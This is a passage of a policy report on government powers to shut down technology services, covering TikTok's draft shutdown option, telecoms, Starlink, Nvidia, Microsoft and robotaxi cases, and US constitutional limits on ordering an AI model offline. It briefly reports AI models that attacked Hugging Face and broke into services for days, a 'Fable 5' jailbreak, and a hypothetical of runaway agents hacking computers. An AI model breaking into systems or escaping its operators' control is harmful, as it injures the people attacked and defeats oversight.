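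He also objected to the list of events, most of which were obvious failures, such as not paying Oracle. Under the list, officials could not act on their own assessment of the danger, or on a suspicion that Beijing was influencing the algorithm that recommends videos. Newman added that they could not act over Chinese access to Americans' data. That is only partly right, since the draft covered ByteDance keeping protected data it should have deleted, but not the data the agreement allowed it to receive.

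Newman also feared that the companies would go to court at each step. The draft would have stopped them from arguing that the agreement was invalid, but they could probably still have disputed whether one of the twelve events had happened.

Better drafting could have dealt with the narrow list. A clause letting officials suspend TikTok whenever they saw a serious danger would also have made detection less important, because they could have acted on suspicion. But TikTok would have had much less reason to sign. It was offering to spend heavily on safeguards in return for some assurance that it could stay, and such a clause would have removed most of it.

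### The end of the talks

TikTok and ByteDance give a different account. They say they believed they were close to a final agreement when CFIUS "without explanation" stopped having meaningful discussions after August 2022. They say they repeatedly asked what had happened and got no substantive answer, and that in March 2023 officials told them ByteDance would have to sell.

Newman listed several contacts during those months. Officials discussed source code and remedies with the company in September 2022, asked in October for annexes it had not yet supplied, and sent questions about news reports in January. But these look more like requests for information than bargaining, and when TikTok asked for a meeting in late November, the Treasury replied that the draft was still under review. TikTok's complaint that real negotiation had stopped is fairly convincing.

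TikTok was partly right to complain about the lack of explanation. Hadero (2024), in *TikTok letter blasts the Biden administration for 'political demagoguery'*, reported TikTok's account of a March 2023 call in which a Treasury official said that senior officials considered the draft insufficient and that the source code would have to leave China. The company learned from this what the government wanted, but little about what was wrong with the draft. Meetings continued until September 2023.

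The public waited much longer for an explanation. In May 2024, after Congress had passed a law forcing a sale, a senior official still declined to tell the Washington Post why the draft was inadequate. Newman's declaration came two months later, and part of his argument about the shutdown option is redacted in the public version.

According to TikTok's lawyers, officials also never accepted an invitation to inspect the Maryland centre where outsiders could examine the source code. A visit would not have revealed secret instructions from Beijing, but declining to look weakens the government's complaint that it could not see enough. Matt Perault, a former Facebook policy director who ran a policy centre partly funded by TikTok, told the Post that the government would have to "play ball" to get the verification it seemed to want. Critics of the draft called it a "catch me if you can" proposal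 because it left the government to find the risks.

### What the court made of the option

When TikTok challenged the forced-sale law, it argued that the draft agreement would have protected national security with less damage to free speech. One of its experts called the shutdown option a "unilateral remedy" and said no other CFIUS agreement had one of that magnitude.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument on December 6, 2024. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that the two sides agreed on what the draft provided but disagreed about whether it was enough. He treated that as a national security judgment for the government, which had spent more than two years in talks. The government had found the option inadequate because its scope was limited and officials could not monitor TikTok, and the judges would not overrule it.

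The judges decided only that the government was entitled to doubt the shutdown option. They did not find that the option would have failed, and they did not test how often Oracle would have caught a breach or how quickly TikTok would have gone offline.

Ginsburg also wrote that the shutdown option would raise "its own set of First Amendment questions" by involving officials in the daily running of a major communications platform, whereas a sale would not. A shutdown power may therefore face free-speech objections, perhaps from users, even when the company offers it voluntarily.

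### A forced sale instead

President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on April 24, 2024. It gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business and end any cooperation with it over the recommendation algorithm. Otherwise, app stores could no longer distribute or update TikTok in the United States, and internet hosts could no longer support it. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well advanced.

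The Act, like the blocked ban of 2020, works through TikTok's suppliers. Suppliers face a maximum penalty of $5,000 for each user who gets access. For 170 million users, that would come to $850 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty is much lower, at $20 million a day.

The government did not have to convince suppliers that TikTok was dangerous. A person familiar with Apple's and Google's thinking told the Washington Post that staff dismissed the government's concerns but had "decided to stay out of harm's way".

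The Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge on January 17, 2025. The next evening, hours before the deadline, TikTok cut off its American users. It returned within a day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until mid-February, even though Trump had already ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. They had good reason to be cautious, because the law remained in effect despite the order.

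Trump kept extending the delay for about a year, though Congress had allowed only one extension. The law had taken TikTok offline for a few hours, but the president could decline to enforce it while he looked for a buyer.

In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that put TikTok's American business into a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% stake at which the law can treat a company as under foreign control. Oracle became one of the main investors and remained responsible for securing American data and the algorithm. The venture was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. The deal kept much of the 2022 plan, but ByteDance no longer owned a majority of the business.

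### The power to see

TikTok's shutdown option would have worked against visible failures, such as a missed deadline or an unpaid contractor. It would have been much less effective against secret cooperation with Beijing, the danger that had led the government to negotiate, because officials might not have known when to use it.

American AI companies are easier to trust in one respect, because they have no parent company subject to Chinese secrecy laws. But officials would still struggle to know what was happening inside them. In June 2026, for example, the White House learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive. A shutdown power would therefore be considerably more useful with California's shorter reporting deadlines than with the 15-day deadline in H.R. 9917.

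The TikTok draft also contains a rule that AI legislators could borrow. If ByteDance had kept Oracle's inspectors away from the source code, TikTok would have had to go offline unless officials decided otherwise. The government would not have needed to prove what ByteDance was hiding. H.R. 9917 has no such rule. A company that shut out inspectors might face a fine, but obstruction alone would not be a covered incident, so the Secretary could not order a shutdown because of it.

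## How have telecoms, satellite, chip, cloud and robotaxi firms responded to shutdown demands?

TikTok offered the US government a shutdown option because it wanted to stay in the American market. In many countries, the law or phone companies' licences already let the government order them to suspend service. Companies in other industries have responded differently to similar demands.

One plausible rule is that firms accept a shutdown power when a government makes it a condition of entering the market, uses it openly and limits it to its own territory. They resist when they would have to build the power into their products, or when it would frighten customers in other countries. This rule fits most of what these companies did, but some of the exceptions are important.

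### Phone companies in Egypt and Myanmar

On January 28, 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government cut off the internet and ordered all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone, one of the largest, obeyed, saying that the authorities had a legal right to issue the order and "we are obliged to comply with it" (Los Angeles Times, *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service*, 2011).

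Vodafone gave another reason for complying when it restored voice calls on Saturday morning. It said the authorities could have closed its network themselves, and that service would then have taken much longer to restore, according to Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011). Vodafone had an interest in saying this after cutting off its customers during an uprising, but the claim is believable because security authorities cut off Telecom Egypt's internet service the same day, as Egypt Independent reported.

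Egypt's government ordered Vodafone by phone to suspend service in Cairo, Alexandria, Suez and Daqahliya, and the company kept recordings. The mobile operators asked the government to tell the public that it had ordered the suspension under Law 10/2003, the country's communications law. According to Egypt Independent, the government made no such statement and let the companies take the blame.

Vodafone was much less accepting a few days later, when the government used its emergency powers to make Vodafone, Mobinil and Etisalat send messages to the Egyptian people. Zawya (2011) reported that Vodafone protested to the authorities and called the situation "unacceptable", stressing that no operator had written the messages.

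The Norwegian company Telenor resisted more openly in Myanmar. When the army seized power on February 1, 2021, Telenor began publishing the orders it received. Telenor (2021) lists twelve directives or forced measures in two weeks. The first was a nationwide network shutdown of less than a day. Orders to block Facebook, Twitter and Instagram followed, then another shutdown of the data network, then almost daily orders to block particular internet addresses. Only one of the twelve was an order to restore service, in eight townships in western Myanmar.

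Telenor required each order in writing and assessed its legal basis, necessity, proportionality and effect on human rights. It still carried orders out, and most of the blocks were still active when the list ended. On February 14 Telenor announced that it could no longer disclose the orders, and later explained that it had to consider its employees' safety. On March 15 mobile data went down across the country. Telenor protested to the regulator, but the shutdown was still in force a month later.

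In July Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese company, for $105 million, more than half of it payable over five years. Telenor's stated reason for leaving was surveillance rather than shutdown orders. In *Continued presence in Myanmar not possible for Telenor*, the company explained that staying would have meant switching on equipment that let the authorities intercept customers' communications. That would have violated Norwegian and international sanctions as well as its own standards.

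By February 2022 Telenor still had not activated the equipment, although its staff were under considerable pressure. NDTV carried a Reuters report that the junta had barred senior foreign telecoms executives from leaving Myanmar without permission while it pressed their companies to install full interception. Telenor completed the sale in March 2022. Its 18 million subscribers kept their service, but the new owner received their call records.

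Vodafone and Telenor both objected more strongly to helping a government use the network than to turning it off, probably partly for legal reasons. Local law gave them a defence for suspending service, but Telenor could not use Myanmar's law to excuse a breach of sanctions at home. A shutdown also ends, at least in principle, and people can see that it has happened, whereas customers may never learn that somebody is listening to them.

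Telenor's experience also shows a weakness in treating a licence as consent. The company entered Myanmar in 2013, hoping to support the country's progress towards democracy. When the army took over, it could use the operators' existing legal obligations for purposes that Telenor would never have agreed to.

### Starlink's terms in India

A government can send police to a phone company's switching centre, but Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is harder to reach because its satellites are in orbit and its managers are mostly in the United States. Indian officials therefore wanted a control centre in India that could suspend the service. A source told the Times of India that the government could not be expected to "knock on their (Starlink's) doors" in an emergency, according to Asianet Newsable's *Centre sets security terms for Starlink*.

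On May 5, 2025, about two weeks after the terrorist attack at Pahalgam in Kashmir, India issued new licence conditions for satellite companies. The law firm AZB & Partners' *Security Conditions under the GMPCS License* (2025) summarises them. Among other things, a company must:

- deny service to particular people, groups or areas during hostilities, or when law enforcement agencies tell it to
- block a malicious terminal immediately (a terminal is the customer's dish or other device)
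- automatically disable a vehicle's terminal when it moves into a restricted area
- keep the functions for interception, monitoring terminals and routing traffic inside India
- send all Indian traffic through gateways in India, the ground stations that connect the satellites to the internet.

The company must demonstrate its monitoring and interception systems before it launches. Terminals on vehicles must report their position every minute or every 2.6 kilometres, whichever comes first. The conditions therefore let India cut off anything from a single dish to a whole region.

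Chakraborty (2025) reported in *DoT rings in tougher satcom norms after Pahalgam terrorist attack* that Starlink's application, pending since November 2022, had stalled partly because the company cited technical limitations and sought a long list of exemptions, including one from the interception rules. Starlink accepted the new conditions in full after they were issued, and received its licence in June 2025. According to Mint's *Permit to Starlink bars copying, decryption of Indian data overseas*, a junior communications minister confirmed that the government granted the licence after the company agreed to the terms.

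In late October 2025, Starlink demonstrated its systems to more than 30 representatives of India's security and telecom agencies, according to *Starlink claims it has fulfilled all the security conditions for India launch* (Sharma). *Starlink says it has complied with all security norms* (Aulakh, 2026) quotes the company's description of "in-country tools needed by authorised agencies" for interception, monitoring, disabling and geofencing (restricting service by location).

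It is unclear from that description who would operate the tools. If Indian agencies can use them without Starlink's help, India has a government-operated control, which none of the American AI proposals would create. Starlink also mentions dedicated Indian employees who work with the security agencies. If those employees operate the tools, the arrangement is closer to an ordinary shutdown order, except that the people who must obey it live in India.

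A cruder method is to close the gateways. Starlink has 20 gateway sites in India and says its service there would stop if the whole ground network shut down. Police could presumably close the sites without asking SpaceX.

Even so, the government had not let Starlink start commercial service by early December 2026. Law enforcement agencies had told the prime minister's office not to give permission unless India controlled the satellite systems, according to Mint's *Starlink says India operations built around security rules*. The communications minister said the home ministry will decide whether the company has met the security requirements, according to Mint's *Scindia says satcom security clearance rests with Home Ministry, denies bias*. Musk blamed "oligarchs" for the delay, but that explanation is less convincing because Starlink's two licensed competitors, both with Indian backers, were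 also waiting for clearance.

*Starlink and Risks for India* (Rao, Ramanathan and Das, 2026) makes the best argument for India's caution. It calls the licence conditions serious but insufficient, because SpaceX keeps operational control of the satellites. SpaceX could therefore deny India service when India needed it, or keep the service on when India wanted it off.

The second danger depends largely on the lasers that newer Starlink satellites use to pass data directly to one another. A message from India could in principle travel through space to a gateway in another country. The licence conditions forbid this even if an Indian gateway fails, and Starlink promises to use the lasers only to connect remote Indian users to gateways in India. But keeping that promise would be up to SpaceX, and India could not force it to comply by closing buildings in the country. NDTV Profit's *Government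 Unlikely To Allow Starlink's Inter-Satellite Laser Links Over Security Concerns* relays a June 2026 report that officials were considering disabling or restricting the links for Indian traffic.

Starlink says nobody has ever switched off its consumer service without the local government's order or consent. That claim covers only consumer service, which may be important. *Starlink's entry into India was frozen*, an article on a Ukrainian government website, recounts a Bloomberg report that Indian officials were worried because SpaceX had restricted access in Ukraine on its own initiative during the war. According to the article, India froze Starlink's approval after the company provided service in Iran without legal permission. Lauren Dreyer, a Starlink vice president, disputed the reported freeze and described the talks with India as productive.

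If the report is right, the Iranian case is the opposite of the Indian one. Starlink had no licence in Iran, so the Iranian government could not impose licence conditions on it.

### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips used for AI and normally has no control over a chip after selling it. Some American politicians want to change that because smugglers have been getting restricted chips into China. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes one lawmaker's 2025 proposal to require chips to verify their location and to restrict when they can start up.

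Of these two features, only the start-up restriction would by itself allow remote disabling, because it can stop a chip from working at all. A location check shows the seller or an official where the chip is, but somebody still has to act on that information. The check becomes a means of remote disabling only if failing it makes the chip shut down.

The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips and obliged exporters to report diverted chips. It did not require a remote off switch, but it directed officials to study whether further security mechanisms were needed.

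The Chinese government was worried about both features. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report of the regulator's claim that Nvidia's chips have location tracking and "can remotely shut down the technology". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The regulator attributed the claim to American AI experts. The quoted passage includes no test results from the regulator itself.

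Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded with a blog post within days, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that Nvidia's chips have any of these features and argues that they never should. Reber was responding both to Beijing, which suspected that the chips already had a kill switch, and to some people in Washington who wanted one.

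Reber mainly argues that a hard-wired switch gives hackers a single point to attack. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it reduced people's trust in the technology. He also lists systems that depend on Nvidia's processors, including CT scanners and air-traffic radar.

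The security argument is serious, because an owner can't easily fix a flaw in hardware. Reber's list of uses is a weaker argument, since a rule could cover only the data-centre chips that already need export licences and exempt those in hospital scanners and games consoles. He also compares a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. That would alarm an ordinary buyer, but supporters of the switch want it for chips that have been smuggled abroad.

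Nvidia accepts remote features if they are optional software and the customer knows about them and agrees to them. It counts "find my phone" as one such feature. Nvidia might accept a location check on the same terms, though smugglers would be the customers least likely to agree.

Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason to object. A Chinese company would hesitate to build a data centre from chips that American officials could turn off, and a Gulf or European company might too. Chinese officials had already summoned Nvidia merely because they suspected its chips had such a switch. Adding one to satisfy one government would have risked Nvidia's sales around the world, whereas Starlink's Indian controls applied only in India.

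### Microsoft's pledge to Europe

Microsoft cannot claim to be unable to turn off its cloud services, because it runs the machines. Its European customers worry that the American government might order a shutdown. In April 2025, when trade tensions were high, Microsoft tried to reassure them.

In *Microsoft announces new European digital commitments*, Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order by every legal means, including litigation. It offered to write this promise into contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. A year later, Microsoft reported that the commitment had become legally binding in government contracts, according to TechRadar's *Trust cannot be claimed. It needs to be earned through our actions* (2026).

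Under Microsoft's plan, European partners would take over its services if a court required the company to suspend them. Microsoft would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use it. This is more useful to a customer than a promise to disobey the court, which Microsoft did not make and might not be able to keep. But the partners would also need suitable machines, trained staff and, before long, security updates.

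Microsoft's promise to sue is useful only if the American government obeys the courts. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had not explained what would happen if the Trump administration ignored a ruling.

A dispute over the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague soon damaged trust in the pledge. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in 2025, and he then lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Microsoft did not say in the statement who had disconnected him.

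Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, was a witness at the February 2026 hearing recorded in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a report by The Register, says Microsoft told the committee that the court, not Microsoft, decided how to respond to the sanction. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence about its dealings with the court and asked for a correction, but it still maintains that the court made the decisions about user access.

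Strictly speaking, Microsoft did not break its pledge, because it had promised to fight an order to stop "cloud operations in Europe" and Khan was one user. But sanctions usually name particular people and organisations, so a customer deciding whether to rely on Microsoft would want to know about cases like his. The pledge is strongest against an order to stop operations across Europe, which is the least likely kind.

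The Computer Weekly opinion article *Microsoft's ICC email block reignites European data sovereignty concerns* argued that the episode showed Microsoft was able and willing to act for the American government. But it considered a wide shutdown very unlikely, because a quarter of the company's revenue comes from European customers. Dutch public bodies reportedly hurried to examine alternatives, and the ICC moved to openDesk, a German office software package.

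The American government seems to have noticed the commercial damage. When it announced sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court on October 9, 2026, it gave the court 180 days to address American concerns before barring American companies from dealing with the court. It also issued a licence allowing email, web hosting and video conferencing in the meantime. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) quotes Peter Harrell of Georgetown University, who called the licence "a win for the US tech sector" and a sign that Washington did not want to encourage Europeans to leave American providers.

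Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk* reported that an outside lawyer, speaking alongside a Microsoft executive in October, told journalists that US law contains no standing kill switch for foreigners' access to American technology. That is correct, but Khan still lost his email. Sanctions on a person can be enough to make companies and their customers cut that person off.

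On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, a mostly Russian-owned Indian oil refiner with about 8% of the country's refining capacity. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara later that month. Employees could not reach their email or the company data they needed for daily operations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

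Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court, accusing it of acting solely on its own interpretation of the sanctions, S&P Global reported. Microsoft restored service within days, before the judge had to rule on whether the suspension was lawful. The court closed the case but told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns and allowed Nayara to return if the trouble recurred, according to ThePrint.

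If Nayara's account is right, Microsoft cut off an important company on another continent without a shutdown order, because it saw a legal risk in a sanctions list. It reversed the decision when a local court became involved, while continuing to discuss the matter with the European Union. When a company operates under several governments, one can punish it for providing a service while another may punish it for stopping. Microsoft's April pledge did not help Nayara because it covered only cloud operations in Europe.

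### Robotaxis in California

Robotaxi companies accept government power to stop their cars as an ordinary part of business. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs state permits to operate in California, and the state can restrict or suspend them. A 2024 California law, AB 1777, also lets emergency officials send a company a geofencing directive for an area such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid the area.

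Officials decide when to issue a directive, but the robotaxi company sends the instruction to its cars. The directive is narrow enough for officials to use routinely. A fire chief whose only option was to stop every driverless car in the state would probably wait much longer to act.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it went further than the state required and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. California's ban did not close the whole service, and a week later Waymo's cars were still operating on city streets.

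In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian. Two days later, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide.

In both cases, California's decision led a company to stop its cars in other states too, where California had no authority. The companies presumably expected another accident to do them more harm than a pause, and regulators in other states were also watching.

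### How well the pattern holds

Government control over market entry explains much of how these firms responded. Starlink asked India for exemptions while its application was pending, then accepted every condition when it could not get a licence otherwise. Vodafone, Telenor and Waymo also needed official permission to operate, and they carried out the orders they received to stop or restrict service, whether or not they agreed with them.

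Openness seems to matter less to whether companies comply. Vodafone and Telenor both wanted the public to know who was responsible for shutdowns, but neither made its compliance depend on that. Vodafone obeyed an order that came by phone, and Telenor stayed in Myanmar for more than a year after it could no longer publish the orders it received.

Fear of losing customers elsewhere explains Nvidia's statement and Microsoft's pledge well, but it doesn't explain Microsoft's decision to cut off Nayara, which was bound to worry other customers outside Europe. A company's lawyers may consider a possible sanctions violation more urgent than a later loss of trust. Anthropic faced a similar choice in June, when it cut off everyone because a mistake about one foreign customer could have been a crime.

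None of the companies discussed here openly defied a binding order to stop its service. Nvidia opposed a kill switch that no law required, and Microsoft promised to fight an order that no government had issued. Telenor's refusal was the clearest, but it concerned interception rather than a shutdown. These cases are good evidence of what companies will say while a law is under discussion, but a proposal is easier to resist than an order, so they are poor evidence that companies would disobey the law once it passed.

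A company that hosts its own AI model is in much the same position as Microsoft. Its customers know it can cut them off, so it can't reassure them as Nvidia did by denying that a switch exists. It can only limit who may demand a shutdown and on what grounds, or help customers prepare for losing the service. An AI company that sells abroad therefore has a commercial reason to want a narrow law with a right of appeal, even if it would prefer no law.

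A government may still refuse a firm that accepts all its terms. India got far more from Starlink than the United States would have from TikTok, including equipment located in India and a demonstration of how to disable the service. Indian security agencies still wanted control of the satellites, much as American officials had wanted TikTok's source code out of China.

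## Would the US Constitution permit a compulsory shutdown power?

An AI company that received a shutdown order could sue while obeying it. The company would probably lose if Congress had passed a law aimed at dangerous conduct and officials had used it to stop such conduct, but it would probably win if officials had used the law to shut down a model because they disliked its answers.

No court has ruled on a government order to shut down a commercial AI model, so these predictions rest on cases about other subjects, including a bookshop, a strip mine, the nation's steel mills and rotten poultry. Two hypothetical examples help in applying those precedents.

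In the runaway case, a company's AI agents have gotten onto other people's computers and are still breaking into systems, and the company can't or won't stop them. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a similar incident in which the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. In the unwelcome chatbot case, a company sells a lawful product that embarrasses the administration, and an official orders it offline.

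### The duty to build a switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain a shutdown capability and obey orders to use it. The duty to maintain the capability is much easier to defend because it doesn't stop anyone from saying or reading anything. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares AI software to the plans for a skyscraper. The plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers, but the First Amendment's protection of speech does not cover functional parts such as the fire exits.

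A company could object that software is speech and that the government was forcing it to write some. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted new code to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so no appeals court ruled on the argument. Courts generally treat code as partly expressive and partly functional. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program online because the order targeted what the program did. A rule about shutdown mechanisms would also target what software does.

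The duty would be harder to defend if it singled out particular subjects. A company that had to build a separate switch for answers about elections could reasonably argue in court that the government was preparing to censor it.

### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

A company ordered to shut down its AI service would invoke the First Amendment, because the order would keep the service's answers from reaching people. Judges have not settled whether the amendment applies. After a teenager's suicide, his mother sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined at that early stage to hold that those words were protected speech.

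The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, asks who is speaking when a chatbot answers, and calls the case law "messy". The free-speech group FIRE argues in *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers express themselves by choosing the training data, tuning the model and writing its standing instructions. Mark and Scher put more weight on the user, who intends to say something and uses the model to say it. They doubt that courts will treat a model as a speaker with rights of its own.

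The company's best argument is the listener's right to receive speech, because nobody has to identify the speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that Americans had a right to receive Communist propaganda from abroad without first asking the post office for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, warns that if chatbot answers had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. That danger will probably persuade most judges to protect ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

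The runaway agents raise a different First Amendment question. FIRE itself notes in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that the same system can be a search engine or an agent that takes action in the world, and that the First Amendment may not apply to both in the same way. An agent breaks into a server by writing text, as a human hacker does, but few people would argue that the Constitution protects the hacker's commands.

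### A newspaper and a bookshop

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the state had used a public nuisance law to stop a scandal sheet that accused local officials of tolerating gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it suppressed future issues over the content of earlier ones.

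National security alone does not justify a prior restraint. Mark and Scher take their standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under that standard, a court may block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a trial judge found that an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb met this test, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

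The government would prefer to rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York had moved to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The closure would also stop the sale of books, but the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply because the prostitution had nothing to do with the books. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that the case would have been different if the state had used the nuisance law as a pretext for closing the shop because of what it sold.

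Shutting down runaway agents resembles closing the bookshop in *Arcara v. Cloud Books*. Millions of people might lose a chatbot because it ran on the same model, but officials would be acting because of the agents' break-ins. Shutting down a chatbot because officials dislike what it says resembles shutting down the newspaper in *Near v. Minnesota*. An official who justified that by calling the chatbot a nuisance or a security risk would be using the kind of pretext that Justice O'Connor described in *Arcara*.

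Real demands can concern both conduct and words. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, who called ChatGPT a public nuisance, asked a court to bar OpenAI from releasing new models in the state until it met a list of conditions, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026). The list includes outside approval of safeguards against automated cyberattacks, which concerns conduct, and a ban on ChatGPT using human-like pronouns, which concerns words. A judge could easily accept one of these conditions and reject the other.

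### How closely a judge would look

If the First Amendment applies, the result depends heavily on whether the order is content-based, meaning it targets speech for its subject or message. A content-based order must pass strict scrutiny, so the government has to prove that the order is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral order faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

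TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that most AI restrictions now under discussion are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. Its examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, both of which single out kinds of conversation. An order to stop agents from breaking into computers would not single out a kind of conversation, and it would very likely pass intermediate scrutiny.

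The harder case is a model that gives dangerous information to people who ask for it. Mark and Scher accept that instructions for a biological weapon would still be speech, but they think the government could restrict them. They cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. In 2025 they suspected that some judges would find loss of control too abstract a danger, though judges are less likely to think so after the Hugging Face breach.

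Graduated measures can therefore raise harder speech questions than a full shutdown. Disabling one capability leaves most users unaffected, but if officials define the capability by its subject, the measure is content-based. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued in July 2026. Mike Masnick, who runs the website Techdirt, has no sympathy for the tools but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" (Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of Techdirt posts). An order to block a list of harmful subjects would face the same objection.

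A judge might also compare a shutdown power to a licensing scheme for speech. Such schemes can be constitutional, but they need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government has to justify each refusal. H.R. 9917 would meet these requirements poorly, because a company would have to sue to challenge an order and the order would never expire. Content-neutral schemes don't need all these protections, so these defects would matter most if officials used the power against a chatbot's opinions.

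### What TikTok v. Garland decided

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, without dissent, a law that could take an app away from 170 million Americans. The Court ruled a week after hearing arguments and stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding in the unsigned main opinion.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then found the law content-neutral, because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting Americans' data and TikTok could not have escaped the law by changing its videos. It also let Congress single out TikTok because of a special characteristic, a foreign adversary's ability to use its control over the app to gather data on a large scale.

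The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. The justices deferred to Congress's predictions about national security and did not require proof that China had already taken the data. The government did not have to choose the mildest remedy, so it could reject the draft agreement, which included a shutdown option. The ban was also conditional, because TikTok could stay if ByteDance sold it.

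The government's second reason was to stop China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw, which looks much more like a concern about content. The Court avoided the problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law just to protect Americans' data. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, doubted that the law was content-neutral and wrote that one person's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion".

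An American AI company has no foreign owner, so the government could not reuse its argument from the TikTok case. The Court said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry". The government's data argument would also be weaker, because the Court relied on the combination of sensitive data, scale and foreign control. AI companies hold a great deal of sensitive data, but so do many American businesses.

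This hardly matters in the runaway case, because protecting people whose computers are under attack is another content-neutral reason that is at least as strong, and it applies wherever the attacking model comes from. The company could also restore its service by regaining control of its agents, much as TikTok could have stayed by changing owners.

Losing the foreign-control argument matters far more for the unwelcome chatbot, because without a hostile government behind the product, little remains to justify a shutdown except the official's dislike of its answers. An official who claimed to have acted for security reasons would have to show that those reasons were enough by themselves. A judge would have less reason to believe this of one official acting in an afternoon than the Supreme Court had to believe it of Congress, which acted after years of investigation and with strong support from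 both parties.

### The WeChat injunction

In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked a similar ban on WeChat, a Chinese app for messages, calls and payments with 19 million regular American users. Users of the app brought the case, and the court found "serious questions" about whether the ban amounted to a prior restraint.

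For many Chinese speakers in America, WeChat had no substitute, because China blocked the big Western apps and many older users could not manage an app in English. Elaine Peng, who ran a mental health charity, used WeChat to reach more than 400 people and had largely failed to move them elsewhere. The judge also found that the government had plenty of evidence about China in general but only "modest" evidence about WeChat. The government could have tried something milder, such as banning the app from its own devices.

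The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The WeChat judge was making a preliminary decision about a six-week-old presidential order, while the Supreme Court was reviewing an Act of Congress that followed years of negotiation over alternatives. TikTok's users also had other places to post videos, though the justices did not rely on that.

Customers who lose one AI model can usually switch to a competitor, so they are more like TikTok's users than Peng's clients. An order that took every frontier model offline would leave them much worse off. But even an order against a single model would have to meet the WeChat ruling's requirement of evidence about the particular product. Lutnick's June letter, which gave no facts about Fable 5, would have been hard to defend under that standard.

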